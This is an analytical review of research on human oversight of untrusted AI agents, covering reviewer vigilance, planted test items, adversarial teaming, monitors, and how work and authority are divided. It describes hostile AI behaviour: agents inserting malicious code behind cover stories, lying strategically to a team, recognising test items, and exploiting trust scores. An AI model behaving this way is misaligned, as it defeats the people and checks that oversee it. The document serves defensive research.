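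Feedback can make this worse. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people became more reluctant to report a rare target when they learned after each decision whether they had been right. Nearly all the feedback confirmed that no target had been present. An engineer gets much the same feedback when one approved request after another turns out to be fine.

Several plausible remedies have failed to eliminate the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists attempts such as showing people which parts of a display they had not looked at, splitting the display in two, and making people wait before answering. Having two people search gave mixed results. Forcing reviewers to wait ten seconds before clicking "approve" will therefore probably not help much.

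### Planted test items

Airports in many countries use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take remedial training. The method is mainly for training and monitoring, but the extra targets might also make screeners better at finding real threats.

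Becker and colleagues tested this idea with 102 students, who searched for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. In the control condition, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. In the other condition, the researchers added 50 displays and gave feedback only on those. They either scattered the extra displays among the 250, all with a T, or put them in a block in the middle, half with a T. Scattering them raised the overall share with a T from 10% to 25%. Both arrangements helped students find more of the real targets, and false alarms remained rare.

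When students had to look for both a T and an O, planting more of one letter helped them mainly with that letter. Eye tracking suggested that the planted items drew people's attention towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display. A further experiment indicated that the benefit came from a belief that targets were common, not from feedback alone.

A company could plant harmful changes among the work its reviewers check, in a copy of the system where approving them would do no damage. If a reviewer caught 35 of 50, the company would estimate a detection rate of 70%, give or take roughly 12 points. To make harmful changes 5% of what reviewers see, it would have to add about 52 for every 1,000 real actions, which takes time.

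Becker and colleagues' results suggest that this would mainly improve detection of the kinds of harm the company had thought to plant. A strategic agent might do a different kind of harm, especially if it had seen the test items. The company should therefore change the items often and keep them where the agent cannot read them. Even then, the detection rate would apply only to harm that resembles the tests.

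*DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to every member of a surveillance team. The system plants objects for unmanned vehicles to find, asks an AI agent questions with known answers, and shows human analysts images that have already been classified. If a member's trust score falls too low, a vehicle has its software reinstalled, an AI is retrained, and a person is replaced.

In a simulation, teams with this system did far better under frequent attack than teams without it, although Wan and colleagues report the mission success rate as about 80% in one place and 60% in another. They assume that outside attackers compromise team members. An AI that could recognise the planted questions would answer them correctly and keep its high score.

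### Training people to suspect

Gay and colleagues point out that the military normally trains operators to trust systems rather than suspect them. *Trust and Suspicion as a Function of Cyber Security* (Alshammari, 2019) concludes from a literature review, interviews and an experiment that Air Force operators need training to detect and respond to cyberattacks. The over-reliant responses to missed attacks support some such training, but they do not show that operators should always be suspicious.

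Constant suspicion may not be possible. Calhoun and colleagues describe preliminary results from 370 people in which suspicion rose, levelled off and then declined. In an experiment with 31 people, group discussion made suspicion stronger, particularly when the researchers had planted someone who voiced it. This could help a team act on a real warning, but one person's hunch could also turn the team against an honest agent. Calhoun and colleagues also suggest that telling people outright to be suspicious may remove their uncertainty. They would then no longer be suspicious in Bobko and colleagues' sense, and might simply distrust the machine.

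Hiring suspicious people would not necessarily improve oversight. Lee and See cite research in which people inclined to trust others were no more gullible than average and were better at predicting who was trustworthy. In one study, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low.

Suspicion also takes time. If an engineer approves 300 requests a day and spends two extra minutes on each, that adds ten hours of work. Spending 20 extra minutes on only the three most dangerous requests adds one hour.

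Operators should therefore learn how to resolve suspicion rather than how to maintain it. They could practise what to do when an agent's report disagrees with an independent record, including which other records to check and how to pause the work while they check. The exercises should include attacks that trigger no alert, since these caused the officers in Gay and colleagues' experiment more trouble than false alarms did.

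Any test of the training should count the harmless actions that reviewers reject as well as the harmful ones they stop. Suppose training raises the share of harmful actions they stop from 60% to 80%, but also raises the share of harmless actions they reject from 1% to 5%. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, then of every 10,000 actions, reviewers would stop two more harmful ones and reject about 400 more harmless ones. This might be worthwhile for deletions of live data, but probably not for routine edits.

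## Adversarial teaming: AI teammates that work against the team

Many AI agents work alongside people as well as under their supervision. They exchange information with human colleagues, take over tasks and check other members' work, so a hostile agent can do harm in ways other than misleading an overseer. Adversarial teaming analysis is the study of human-AI teams in which a member may be working against the others. It differs from red teaming, in which people play attackers to test a system. It appears to have no settled method, although several authors have worked on parts of the problem.

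Methods for analysing teams mostly leave out hostility. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, examine each point where a person and a machine exchange information. The analyst asks whether the person intends to use the machine's output as its designer meant, which covers deliberate abuse. The questions about the machine concern properties such as accuracy and stability, but not intent. In their example, an AI recommends a landing order for aircraft and keeps changing it. An analyst using the method would look for an unstable algorithm, but not for an AI trying to wear the controller down. Larwood and colleagues leave a security perspective to future work. Similarly, *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* treats "misaligned intent" between operators and drones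 as a failure of coordination.

Research on insider threats assumes that an insider may be hostile. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) classifies human and AI insiders by whether they mean to do harm, how far an outsider directs them, and what they have access to. It notes that most known human insiders turned against their organisation after joining it, so vetting on arrival would have missed them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared a safety case for an AI with guidance on human insiders, and found that the safety case did not consider that the AI might influence employees or help another hostile party gain access.

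*Game-Theoretic Learning-Based Mitigation of Insider Threats* (2025) models a team member who estimates a teammate's hidden intention from the teammate's behaviour. The member's strategy gradually approaches the one that would be best if the intention were known. This helps if the early harm is small, but not if the first harmful act is irreversible.

### Nine ways of working together

A hazard analysis built for honest teams is a good starting point because it lists what the members depend on one another for. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024) extends STPA to teams whose members share control of something. The resulting method, STPA-Teaming, relies on nine kinds of interaction. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi defined them in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (2023) and looked for them in 101 examples from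 aerospace.

Their classification allows for "adversarial" intent alongside cooperative and mixed motives, but the method is about collaboration. The last column of the table extends the list to a hostile coding agent and is not part of Kopeikin's work.

| Interaction | In a cooperative team | What a hostile agent could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lateral coordination | Members tell one another what they plan to do | Announce one plan and carry out another |
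| Mutually closing control loops | One member supplies feedback or an action that another needs | Report that an engineer's command worked when it did not |
| Cognitive alignment | Members keep their beliefs about the work consistent | Give two engineers different accounts |
| Shared authority | More than one member can give the same command | Reverse a colleague's command |
| Transfer of authority | One member hands control to another | Hand over a problem too late, or leave out an important fact |
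| Dynamic authority | What each member may do changes during the work | Keep using a permission after the need for it has passed |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who supervises whom changes | Seek a role in which it supervises its own checker |
| Dynamic membership | Members join and leave | Wait until an experienced reviewer has left |
| Dynamic connectivity | The links between members change | Blame a broken link for its silence |

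Almost every entry in the last column could also happen by accident. For example, an honest agent may hand over a problem late because it was slow to notice the problem. Teaching the agent to recognise trouble sooner would help only if the agent is honest. An independent alarm that tells the engineer when the service slows down would help either way, provided the agent cannot silence it.

Mutual help is a particular problem. An agent that confirms the engineer's commands have taken effect is useful because the engineer can stop checking, but checking would have exposed a false confirmation.

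### Commands that are dangerous in combination

In ordinary STPA, each unsafe control action belongs to one controller. STPA-Teaming also covers combinations of commands that are unsafe together, including those that arise from gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. With two members and two commands, each member either gives or does not give each command, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. With three members and three commands, there are 512. Kopeikin therefore developed an algorithm to keep the number manageable.

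Suppose an engineer and an agent can each back up a storage volume and each delete it, and the volume holds the only copy of some data. The dangerous combinations are those in which somebody deletes the volume and nobody backs it up. There are three of these among the 16:

| Engineer | Dangerous if the agent |
| --- | --- |
| Neither backs up nor deletes | Deletes without backing up |
| Deletes without backing up | Does not back up, whether or not it also deletes |
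| Backs up, whether or not she also deletes | (never) |

In an honest team, the main danger is that each member thinks the other has made the backup. They can prevent this by agreeing who makes it, and the agent would be a reasonable choice. If the agent may be hostile, the engineer has to assume that it will pick the worst response to whatever she does. Only the last row is then safe, so she must make the backup herself or have a system outside the agent's control make it.

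The order of the commands matters too. STPA-Teaming considers separately whether one member's action starts or ends before another's. Even if the engineer starts a backup, the agent could delete the volume before the backup is complete. The constraint must therefore be that the storage service will not delete a volume until a complete backup exists. The agent must also be unable to delete the backup, a command this example left out. An analyst could easily forget to list that command because an honest agent would have little reason to use it.

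Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together and found causes of unsafe control that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This suggests the method is useful for cooperative teams. Nobody seems to have tested whether the adversarial version would find more than a good security analyst would.

### A trivia game with a hostile teammate

To study how people respond to a hostile teammate, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, had 75 university students play 25 rounds of trivia in teams of three, with an AI as a fourth member. In each round, the players first answered a question alone. They then saw the AI's answer, discussed the question, and divided influence points among themselves and the AI, before learning the correct answer and their score.

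The team scored the points that went to members with the right answer:

Score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ pⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the number of points that player i gives to member j, and pⱼ is 1 if member j is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose each of the three players has 100 points and gives 40 to the AI and 20 to each player, including themselves. If only one player is right, the team scores 60 out of 300. If the AI is right as well, it scores 180. A team therefore scores higher when its players work out which members to believe.

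For the first ten rounds, the AI was helpful and gave the right answer 75% of the time. For the remaining 15, it tried to lower the team's score, using a model of how the players' trust would change. This made it a strategic component, although the researchers had given it its aim. It could only propose answers, not argue for them.

Musaffar and colleagues tested two versions of the hostile AI. One used a model of trust from psychology, and the other used a model trained on data from earlier games. Average scores fell under both, but the drop was statistically significant only for the 13 teams that faced the data-trained version (p < 0.01), not for the 12 that faced the psychology-based one (p = 0.12). The 2026 conference version of *Learning to Lie* adds that the psychological model predicted how players rated their teammates nearly as well as the data-trained model did.

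These comparisons are with the first ten rounds, when the AI was helping, so part of the fall comes from losing a good adviser. For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose the players are right 42% of the time, close to the average accuracy in the early rounds, and give the AI 40% of their points. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs*, which uses the same games, reports that the AI attacked in 260 of the 375 hostile rounds. If it gave a wrong answer in each of those rounds and a right one in the rest, it was right 31% of the time.

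| AI teammate | Average share of the available points |
| --- | --- |
| Helpful, right 75% of the time | 55% |
| None | 42% |
| Hostile, right 31% of the time | 38% |

On these assumptions, about three quarters of the fall in team performance comes from losing the AI's help, and the rest from the AI making the team do worse than it would with no AI. The harm was probably greater than this estimate, because the AI chose when to lie. A comparison with teams that had no AI would show how much harm it did.

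The players did learn to distrust the AI. The points they gave to its answers fell as the game went on, and fell more steeply under the version that did more damage. But Musaffar and colleagues concluded that the distrust came too late, after significant harm, so falling trust does not show that a team has protected itself. The distrust may also not have been state suspicion, since a player may just have thought that the AI was bad at trivia.

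The teams did not learn to give more weight to their best player or less to their worst. They also gave the AI more weight on harder questions, where they were least able to check its answers. Near the end of the game, the AI lied more aggressively because it had less to lose if the team stopped trusting it. A company that relies on an agent's incentive to keep its reputation should therefore expect less protection near the end of the agent's assignment.

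The players had an unusual advantage because they learned the right answer after every round. Musaffar and colleagues point out that feedback in real work is often late or ambiguous. But the players were also students with little at stake, and they had only 25 rounds to get to know the AI.

### Several people who rely on one AI

Having several overseers instead of one lets them correct one another, but this works poorly if they all rely on the same AI. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), 17 people identified targets from a simulated drone in virtual reality. A coloured marker showed an AI's assessment of each object, and the participants knew it could be wrong. The researchers then combined the individual answers to simulate teams.

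In poor light, a majority vote of eight people was right 99% of the time when the marker was correct. When the marker was wrong, the vote was right only 42.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and teams of two did slightly better, at 46.5%. Voting improves accuracy when people are usually right and make different mistakes, but here the marker led most of them to the same mistake.

Weighting the votes by brain signals recorded before each answer raised accuracy to 68.3%. This was below the best individual's 82.6%, and the method would require reviewers to wear electrodes. The AI in this experiment was wrong but did not act strategically, and the team members never talked. Discussion might have helped them or spread the error.

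Teams made up only of AIs have given mixed results. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) describes a test in which one AI had to sabotage its team's decisions about what to keep after a crash on the Moon or an accident at sea. The teams performed only slightly worse. The proposed explanation is that they tended to compromise, which diluted the views of the saboteur but also those of any expert. For example, if five members average their rankings equally, a member who places an item ten positions higher than the others do moves the result by only two positions, whether that member is the saboteur or the expert.

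By contrast, when Musaffar and colleagues had language models replay the trivia games and allocate the points, the hostile AI lowered every model's score. The models that reasoned step by step lost the most, partly because they had scored best without an attack. So replacing human colleagues with AIs would not reliably protect a team.

### Five hours with a coding agent

The trivia players could see that their AI was often wrong, but a developer may not find out for months that an agent's code is harmful. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), more than 100 developers each spent about five hours on a programming task with an agent based on one of four leading models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or MiniMax-M2.7. The agents tried to insert malicious code, and 94% of the developers failed to detect the sabotage.

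The participants' comments suggest that they missed the harmful code because they reviewed little of the code, the agent had a plausible cover story, and they trusted the agent too much. Only the cover story is specific to deception. Someone who barely reads the code would also miss an honest security mistake, so part of the 94% probably reflects how people check any agent's work. To separate these effects, researchers could give some developers the same harmful code without the cover story and see how many more of them notice it.

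Adding more reviewers of the same kind would be an expensive way to catch the sabotage. If each reviewer independently had a 6% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one noticed would be 12% with two reviewers, and it would take 12 reviewers to get above 50%. In practice they would do worse, because most of them would probably believe the same cover story.

A warning helped more. In one condition, a safety monitor alerted developers to the malicious code. This reduced the sabotage's success, but 56% of the participants still accepted the code. Comparing this figure with the earlier 94% is not a good way to measure the monitor's effect, because the 94% are people who did not detect the sabotage, whether or not they accepted the code. The 56% is also less precise if it comes from a small group. With 25 people, its margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, compared with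 about five for the 94%.

Ignoring a warning can be reasonable. If fewer than 2% of a monitor's alarms are real, as in the earlier example of rare harm, a developer who dismisses one is usually right. Judging those who ignored the monitor therefore requires knowing how often it also flagged harmless code.

The agents sabotaged the work because the experiment required it, so the study measures how well people detect sabotage, not how common it is. Developers who must maintain the code, or who would be blamed for a breach, might check more carefully than the study's participants did. But they might also be more tired, and they would have far more code to read on a real project. The study is strong evidence against relying on a developer's approval as the main safeguard, and a reason to reconsider who may release code that a monitor has flagged.

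### Judging a teammate by its actions

An automated overseer could watch the whole team's behavior for signs of hostility. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* tested language models on recordings of the trivia games. The models saw the players' chat, everyone's choices and the allocation of points, but not the questions, and had to decide whether the AI was helpful or malicious. The AI was malicious in half of the recordings in the table, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

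| Rounds shown | Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | o3 | 82.0% |
| 10 | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% |
| 10 | GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% |
| 10 | GPT-4o | 51.2% |
| 5 | o3 | 82.4% |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 | 79.4% |
| 5 | GPT-4.1-mini, without reasoning | 50.0% |
| 5 | GPT-4.1-mini, without reasoning, after training on 50 examples | 82.6% |

The models' main weakness was that they tended to assume good faith. When given only one round at a time, none of them flagged anything without training. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini on 50 rounds, it caught every hostile round but also flagged about 18% of the normal ones. To reduce false alarms, the researchers had the overseer call the AI malicious only after several flags. Accuracy peaked at about 78% with a threshold of three flags.

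That threshold would not work for longer tasks. At an 18% false alarm rate, an honest teammate would collect about 18 flags in 100 rounds. The overseer would have to count flags within a fixed period, or compare the flag rate with the rate expected from an honest teammate.

It is also unclear how much the language models add. The paper describes the overseer as having no access to the correct answers, but its description of the data and its instructions to the models both include them. With the correct answers, a simple rule could flag the AI whenever it gets five or fewer of ten questions right. If a helpful AI is right 75% of the time and a hostile one 31%, this rule would be correct about 93% of the time. The paper reports that simple rules do not easily identify the hostile behaviour, so this calculation may overstate the rule's accuracy, perhaps because the lies were not spread evenly.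 The rule would also flag an honest AI that was bad at trivia, and in most real work nobody has the correct answers needed to apply it.

The recordings came from games with real people, but no overseer has yet intervened in a live game, so nobody knows whether players would act on its warnings. The developers in the coding study often ignored the warnings they received. The models are also fairly old, and newer ones may do better. The paper warns that an adversary could adapt its behaviour to such an overseer, so it recommends using one alongside other safeguards.

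### Bait tasks

A team can test a teammate with a task whose answer is already known, rather than wait for it to reveal itself. DASH, a system by Wan and colleagues, plants such bait tasks for every member of a surveillance team. It first gives each member a trust score. A member whose score falls below 0.3 has to complete a bait task, and failing it triggers a repair or replacement.

Wan and colleagues tested DASH only in simulation, running each version 100 times. One version repairs members as soon as their trust scores fall, without first using bait to test them, so comparing it with the full system shows how much the bait helps. When members were most vulnerable to attack, the full system completed over 80% of its missions, against about 60% without bait and 10% for a team with no defences. The full system also cost about 50% more to run than the undefended team.

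These results depend on the probabilities that the researchers chose. In the standard settings, an attack succeeds 30% of the time against a vehicle, 10% against an AI and 5% against a human analyst. The simulation also represents the analyst as a set of numbers, so it cannot show how people would react to constant testing or to the news that a colleague had failed.

The trust score has a weakness that a strategic member could exploit. Apart from a slow decay over time, it is:

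T = (tasks that matched the consensus + 10) / (all tasks + 10)

A new member who gets everything wrong falls below 0.3 after 24 tasks. One who first completes 100 tasks correctly would have to get the next 257 wrong to fall that low. The decay would reduce this number, but a member with a long record of good work could still do a lot of harm before its score fell below 0.3. If the score were the share of the last ten tasks that matched the consensus, eight wrong answers among those ten would trigger a test, whatever the member had done before. Neither score would help against an agent that waits for one big opportunity to do harm.

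## Dividing work and authority between people and an untrusted AI

A company has to decide what an AI agent may do before the agent acts, because a trust score that drops after the agent has deleted data comes too late to prevent the loss. Human-factors researchers have studied how to divide tasks between people and machines, known as function allocation, since 1951, mostly by asking what each can do. With an untrusted AI, a designer also has to ask what harm the AI could do on purpose with each task it gets.

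### From Fitts's list to requirements for a team

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed 11 abilities. People appeared better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering a lot for a long time, reasoning from examples and exercising judgement. Machines appeared better at fast and forceful responses, routine repetition, deduction, doing many things at once, and storing information briefly before erasing it completely. A designer who took the list literally would automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to people.

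De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, point out that Fitts's team hedged the list because nobody could foresee what machines people would build. The hedge was wise, because current coding agents rival people at several abilities the list assigns to humans, such as recalling relevant facts. The list also credits machines with erasing information completely, which is no longer safe to assume. In one of Mylius's scenarios, an agent deliberately keeps information where a memory reset does not reach.

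The list's best-known critics are Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods argue that dividing tasks by who does what better cannot work, because automation changes the work that people do. They would rather ask how people and machines can get along together. For example, an engineer whose agent writes the code has a new job, reading unfamiliar code, which takes different skills.

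De Winter and Dodou reply that the list is a good theory of which tasks get automated, since performance is the main reason for automating anything, and that it is not meant to guide engineers. They may be right, but that leaves designers with little guidance.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A company might let an agent collect error logs and diagnose a fault by itself, but only recommend a repair, which an engineer then installs. The main test of such a design is its effect on people's performance, followed by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its decisions and actions.

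Keeping the last stage manual protects a company less than it seems to if the agent is untrusted, because an agent that selects and interprets the logs can make a harmful repair look like the obvious choice.

*Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) sets out five requirements for dividing work within a team. Each member must be able to do each of its tasks, and all of them together. The division must not require unreasonable coordination, and it must suit the way the work unfolds. Designers must also choose the division deliberately, instead of automating what they can and leaving people an incoherent set of remaining tasks.

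Dividing work between people and an AI can separate authority to carry out a task from responsibility for the outcome, which usually stays with a person. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues write in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that this split creates work, because whoever is responsible has to monitor whoever has the authority.

The criteria in this literature are ability, workload and coherent responsibility, and a skilled saboteur with time to spare would meet all of them. Feigh and Pritchett remark that nobody can assess automation for loyalty or benevolence, but they use this to argue that it cannot bear responsibility, not to decide what it may do. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) is a partial exception because it considers trust when deciding how people and autonomous agents share tasks. But trust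 in a machine often means confidence that it will work, and an agent that works well can still pursue the wrong goal.

### What security does about insiders

Banks and armed forces have long had to give power to people who might abuse it. Three of their rules are useful here because they limit what any insider can do, even when no one knows who is dishonest.

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. Companies usually set access by role because changing an employee's permissions for every task would be impractical. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents do not need this compromise, because their tasks arrive as text that software can translate into permissions. An agent asked to correct a spelling mistake on one web page would get access only to that page. Even a very capable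 agent cannot misuse credentials it was never given. But the permissions depend on the task description, so an agent that writes the descriptions for its own helpers could obtain more access for them than they need.

Checking permissions one at a time also misses some dangers, according to *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026). An agent with no access to payroll records may still have the authority to approve someone else's access. Harmless permissions can also be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that can both read customers' error reports and post to a public forum can publish the reports.

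Separation of duties divides a sensitive process so that nobody controls all of it. The practice comes from accounting, where a clerk enters a payment and someone else approves it. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that AI agents rely on, has a simple version in which authors cannot publish their own documents. The server enforces the rule, so a program cannot avoid it by bypassing the user interface.

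The two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together on a critical step, such as launching a nuclear missile. Its strength depends on the two being independent. If each officer independently has a 1% chance of being a traitor, the chance that both are traitors is 1 in 10,000. If two copies of one AI model replace the officers, and each has a 1% chance of having a hidden aim, the chance that both have one could be close to 1%, so requiring the second copy's approval would add almost no protection.

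*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that agents can also defeat separation of duties by approving one another's requests. A company that assigns payments to one agent and approvals to another has separated the duties only if neither agent can influence the other.

### Four limits on an untrusted AI

These rules imply that an AI should not be the only source of evidence about itself, approve its own proposals, control the means of stopping it, or decide how much work its reviewers get.

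The company needs records other than the agent's own report, for the same reason that accountants do not let the person who handles the cash also keep the books.

The rule against an agent approving its own proposals has to cover copies of the agent and any other agent it instructs. Otherwise the agent could get around the rule by asking a helper to click "approve".

Under least privilege, the agent does not control the means of stopping it, since it does not need that control to write code. An honest agent should still be able to halt itself when it notices something wrong, but it must not be able to block or delay a stop command from someone else, and the command must work without its cooperation.

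The insider rules do not cover the load on reviewers, because a dishonest clerk, unlike an agent, cannot file 10,000 requests in an afternoon. Feigh and Pritchett want designers to check that each team member can handle its workload. When the AI is untrusted, designers also have to prevent one member from changing another's workload. The company should therefore cap the number of requests each reviewer receives in a day. Requests above the cap have to wait, and none should be approved just because a deadline has passed.

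### A coding agent, function by function

Suppose a software company has to divide seven functions between its engineers and a capable coding agent. If the company considered only ability, it could give the agent all seven and leave the engineers with only the responsibility. The agent writes code quickly, can read every log, and would often be the first to detect a problem.

The table shows how the division changes if the AI is untrusted.

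| Function | By ability | For an untrusted AI | Cost of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposing changes | Agent | Agent, within tasks that an engineer assigns | The agent leaves problems that nobody asked it to fix |
| Testing | Agent writes and runs the tests | Agent may add tests, but engineers write the ones a change must pass, and a separate service runs them | Engineers spend time on tests, and the agent waits for results |
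| Reviewing | A second copy of the agent | A different model reviews every change, and an engineer also reviews those that are hard to undo | A second AI to pay for, and hours of engineers' time |
| Holding credentials | Agent | A credential service, which carries out permitted operations without revealing any passwords | Work stalls when a task needs a permission that nobody foresaw |
| Deploying | Agent | A deployment service, which releases only the exact version that passed review | Urgent repairs take longer |
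| Monitoring | Agent | The servers write the logs, and a different model reads them and alerts engineers | More false alarms, because the monitor knows less about the work than the agent does |
| Stopping | Agent | Engineers on call, or an automatic limit, using controls that the agent cannot reach | Someone has to be on call, and mistaken stops interrupt good work |

The agent keeps the function it is best at, proposing changes. Most other functions go to ordinary software instead of people. Running tests on a separate service, withholding passwords and storing logs elsewhere mainly take engineering effort at the start. Reviewing takes people's attention every day, so the company has to ration it.

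If the agent proposes 100 changes a day and an engineer spends ten minutes on each, reviewing takes almost 17 hours. Suppose ten of the changes are hard to undo because they delete data or alter who can log in. Reviewing only those ten, at half an hour each, takes five hours and lets the engineers look much more closely. The deployment service, not the agent, has to identify which changes are hard to undo.

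The limit on load matters when the agent becomes more productive. If it submits 20 such changes a day and the engineers still have five hours, each change gets 15 minutes. With a limit of ten a day, each still gets 30 minutes, but a backlog grows until the company hires more reviewers or the agent slows down. Companies will be tempted to drop the limit to avoid that backlog.

Credentials go to a service rather than to the engineers because people are not very good at protecting them either. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) studied 4,022 sets of changes that coding agents had submitted to software projects. People, not agents, had introduced 67.6% of the genuine passwords and other secrets that leaked into the code. Existing human and automated checks missed 81.1% of the leaked secrets before the code became part of the project. Moving passwords from the agent to the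 engineers would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

### The objection that people approve almost anything

The new division gives engineers more to approve, and people are bad at spotting problems in the work they approve. If an AI reviewer would have caught more of those problems, this part of the change makes the company less safe.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides good evidence that people asked to approve an AI's actions often let dangerous ones through. Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask its users for permission before most risky steps, and they approved 97% of these requests. To find out whether they were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an AI reviewer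 blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

Anthropic sells the product, and careful engineers would probably do better than the testers, who had no projects of their own at risk. Still, a company that replaced the AI reviewer with people like these testers would let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands (910 instead of 116).

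Using both the testers and the AI reviewer would have helped very little in this study. Together they would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the AI alone, because the testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the AI missed. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16 of those commands. The commands that the AI missed were apparently harder for people as well.

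Users also voluntarily give up approving the agent's actions. By June 2026, nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from a command line had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. The requests were tedious enough that people stopped wanting to see them, so the agent could act without approval and without having to evade anyone.

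Mitchell and colleagues describe a plausible way this could get worse, though they do not measure it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The model would then become better at getting approval, without anyone intending it, but not necessarily better at the work. Developers can guard against this by not training on approvals that nobody has checked.

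In August 2026 Anthropic made the AI reviewer the default for individual and small-team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is close to the division in the table, but human review is worthwhile only if it works better than in the study.

### Giving people decisions they can make well

One way to improve review is to ask people for fewer, more important decisions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. People are evidently willing to say no when a decision seems worth their time. But many users probably rejected harmless plans because they wanted something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people detect harmful plans. Approving a plan also doesn't restrict the agent unless the agent's permissions enforce it. If an engineer approves a plan to edit three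 files, the credential service should let the agent edit only those three.

Even testers who had seen few requests missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so the reviewers' work has to change as well as the number of requests. Neogi and colleagues note that Fitts's report called people poor at *passive* monitoring, not at monitoring in general, so reviewers may do better with an active task.

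*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases, or to learn where the AI was weak and check there. This makes sense if the AI is honest, but a strategic AI could do harm in the kind of work it is known to do well. Reviewers of an untrusted AI should therefore also check some cases that they pick at random.

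Mitchell and colleagues suggest an agent should finish a logical unit of work and present it all at once, so the reviewer can see how the parts fit together. This would help the reviewer catch commands that are dangerous only in combination. But a harmful line is easier to miss among 2,000 lines than among 20, so the units should stay small.

They also want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit when the work is approved. In most coding tools, the person who approves a command is also waiting for the task to finish. A colleague would have less reason to hurry, but would first have to learn what the task was about.

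Making steps reversible reduces the number of decisions that need a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can edit files inside a project without a check, because the project's history lets people inspect and undo the edits. Reviewers can then concentrate on hard-to-undo steps, such as deleting cloud storage. This works only if the agent cannot alter the history and somebody notices the harm in time to undo it. A data leak cannot be undone, because nobody can make an outsider forget the data.

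Gradual release has a similar limitation. If a company releases each change to 1% of its customers for a day, an accidental fault will usually appear while it affects few people. But a strategic agent could write code that behaves well until the release is complete, so the company would need to be able to undo a change long after the trial period.

Tasks that are easier to check than to do are good candidates for an untrusted AI. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a slow database search. Software can run 10,000 old searches through the new version and confirm that it gives the same answers in less time. Checking that the code does nothing else is much harder, because the engineer would have to rule out every harmful addition. The company can make this easier by running the new code with read-only access to the database and no network access. The remaining danger is that the code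 gives a wrong answer to a search that was not among the 10,000.

For open-ended work, such as designing a login system, there may be no easy way to check the result completely. An engineer might then design the system and let the agent write the parts that have clear tests. This uses less of the agent's ability, but people can verify the work it does.

### A second AI as reviewer

An AI reviewer can read every change without getting tired, but it may share the agent's faults or aims.

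Anthropic designed its reviewer to see the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision. When the reviewer was also shown the agent's messages and the results of its commands, it was worse at catching real cases in which the agent had gone too far. Carlucci and colleagues worried that an agent's rationale would anchor human reviewers, and this result suggests that an AI reviewer can have the same problem.

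The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed nine (17%) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up" has not necessarily consented to a deletion. This suggests it would be better to have the AI recognise dangerous commands, which people in the study did badly, and have the user say what they meant, which they know best. Before a permanent deletion, the system should ask the user directly instead of inferring consent from an earlier remark.

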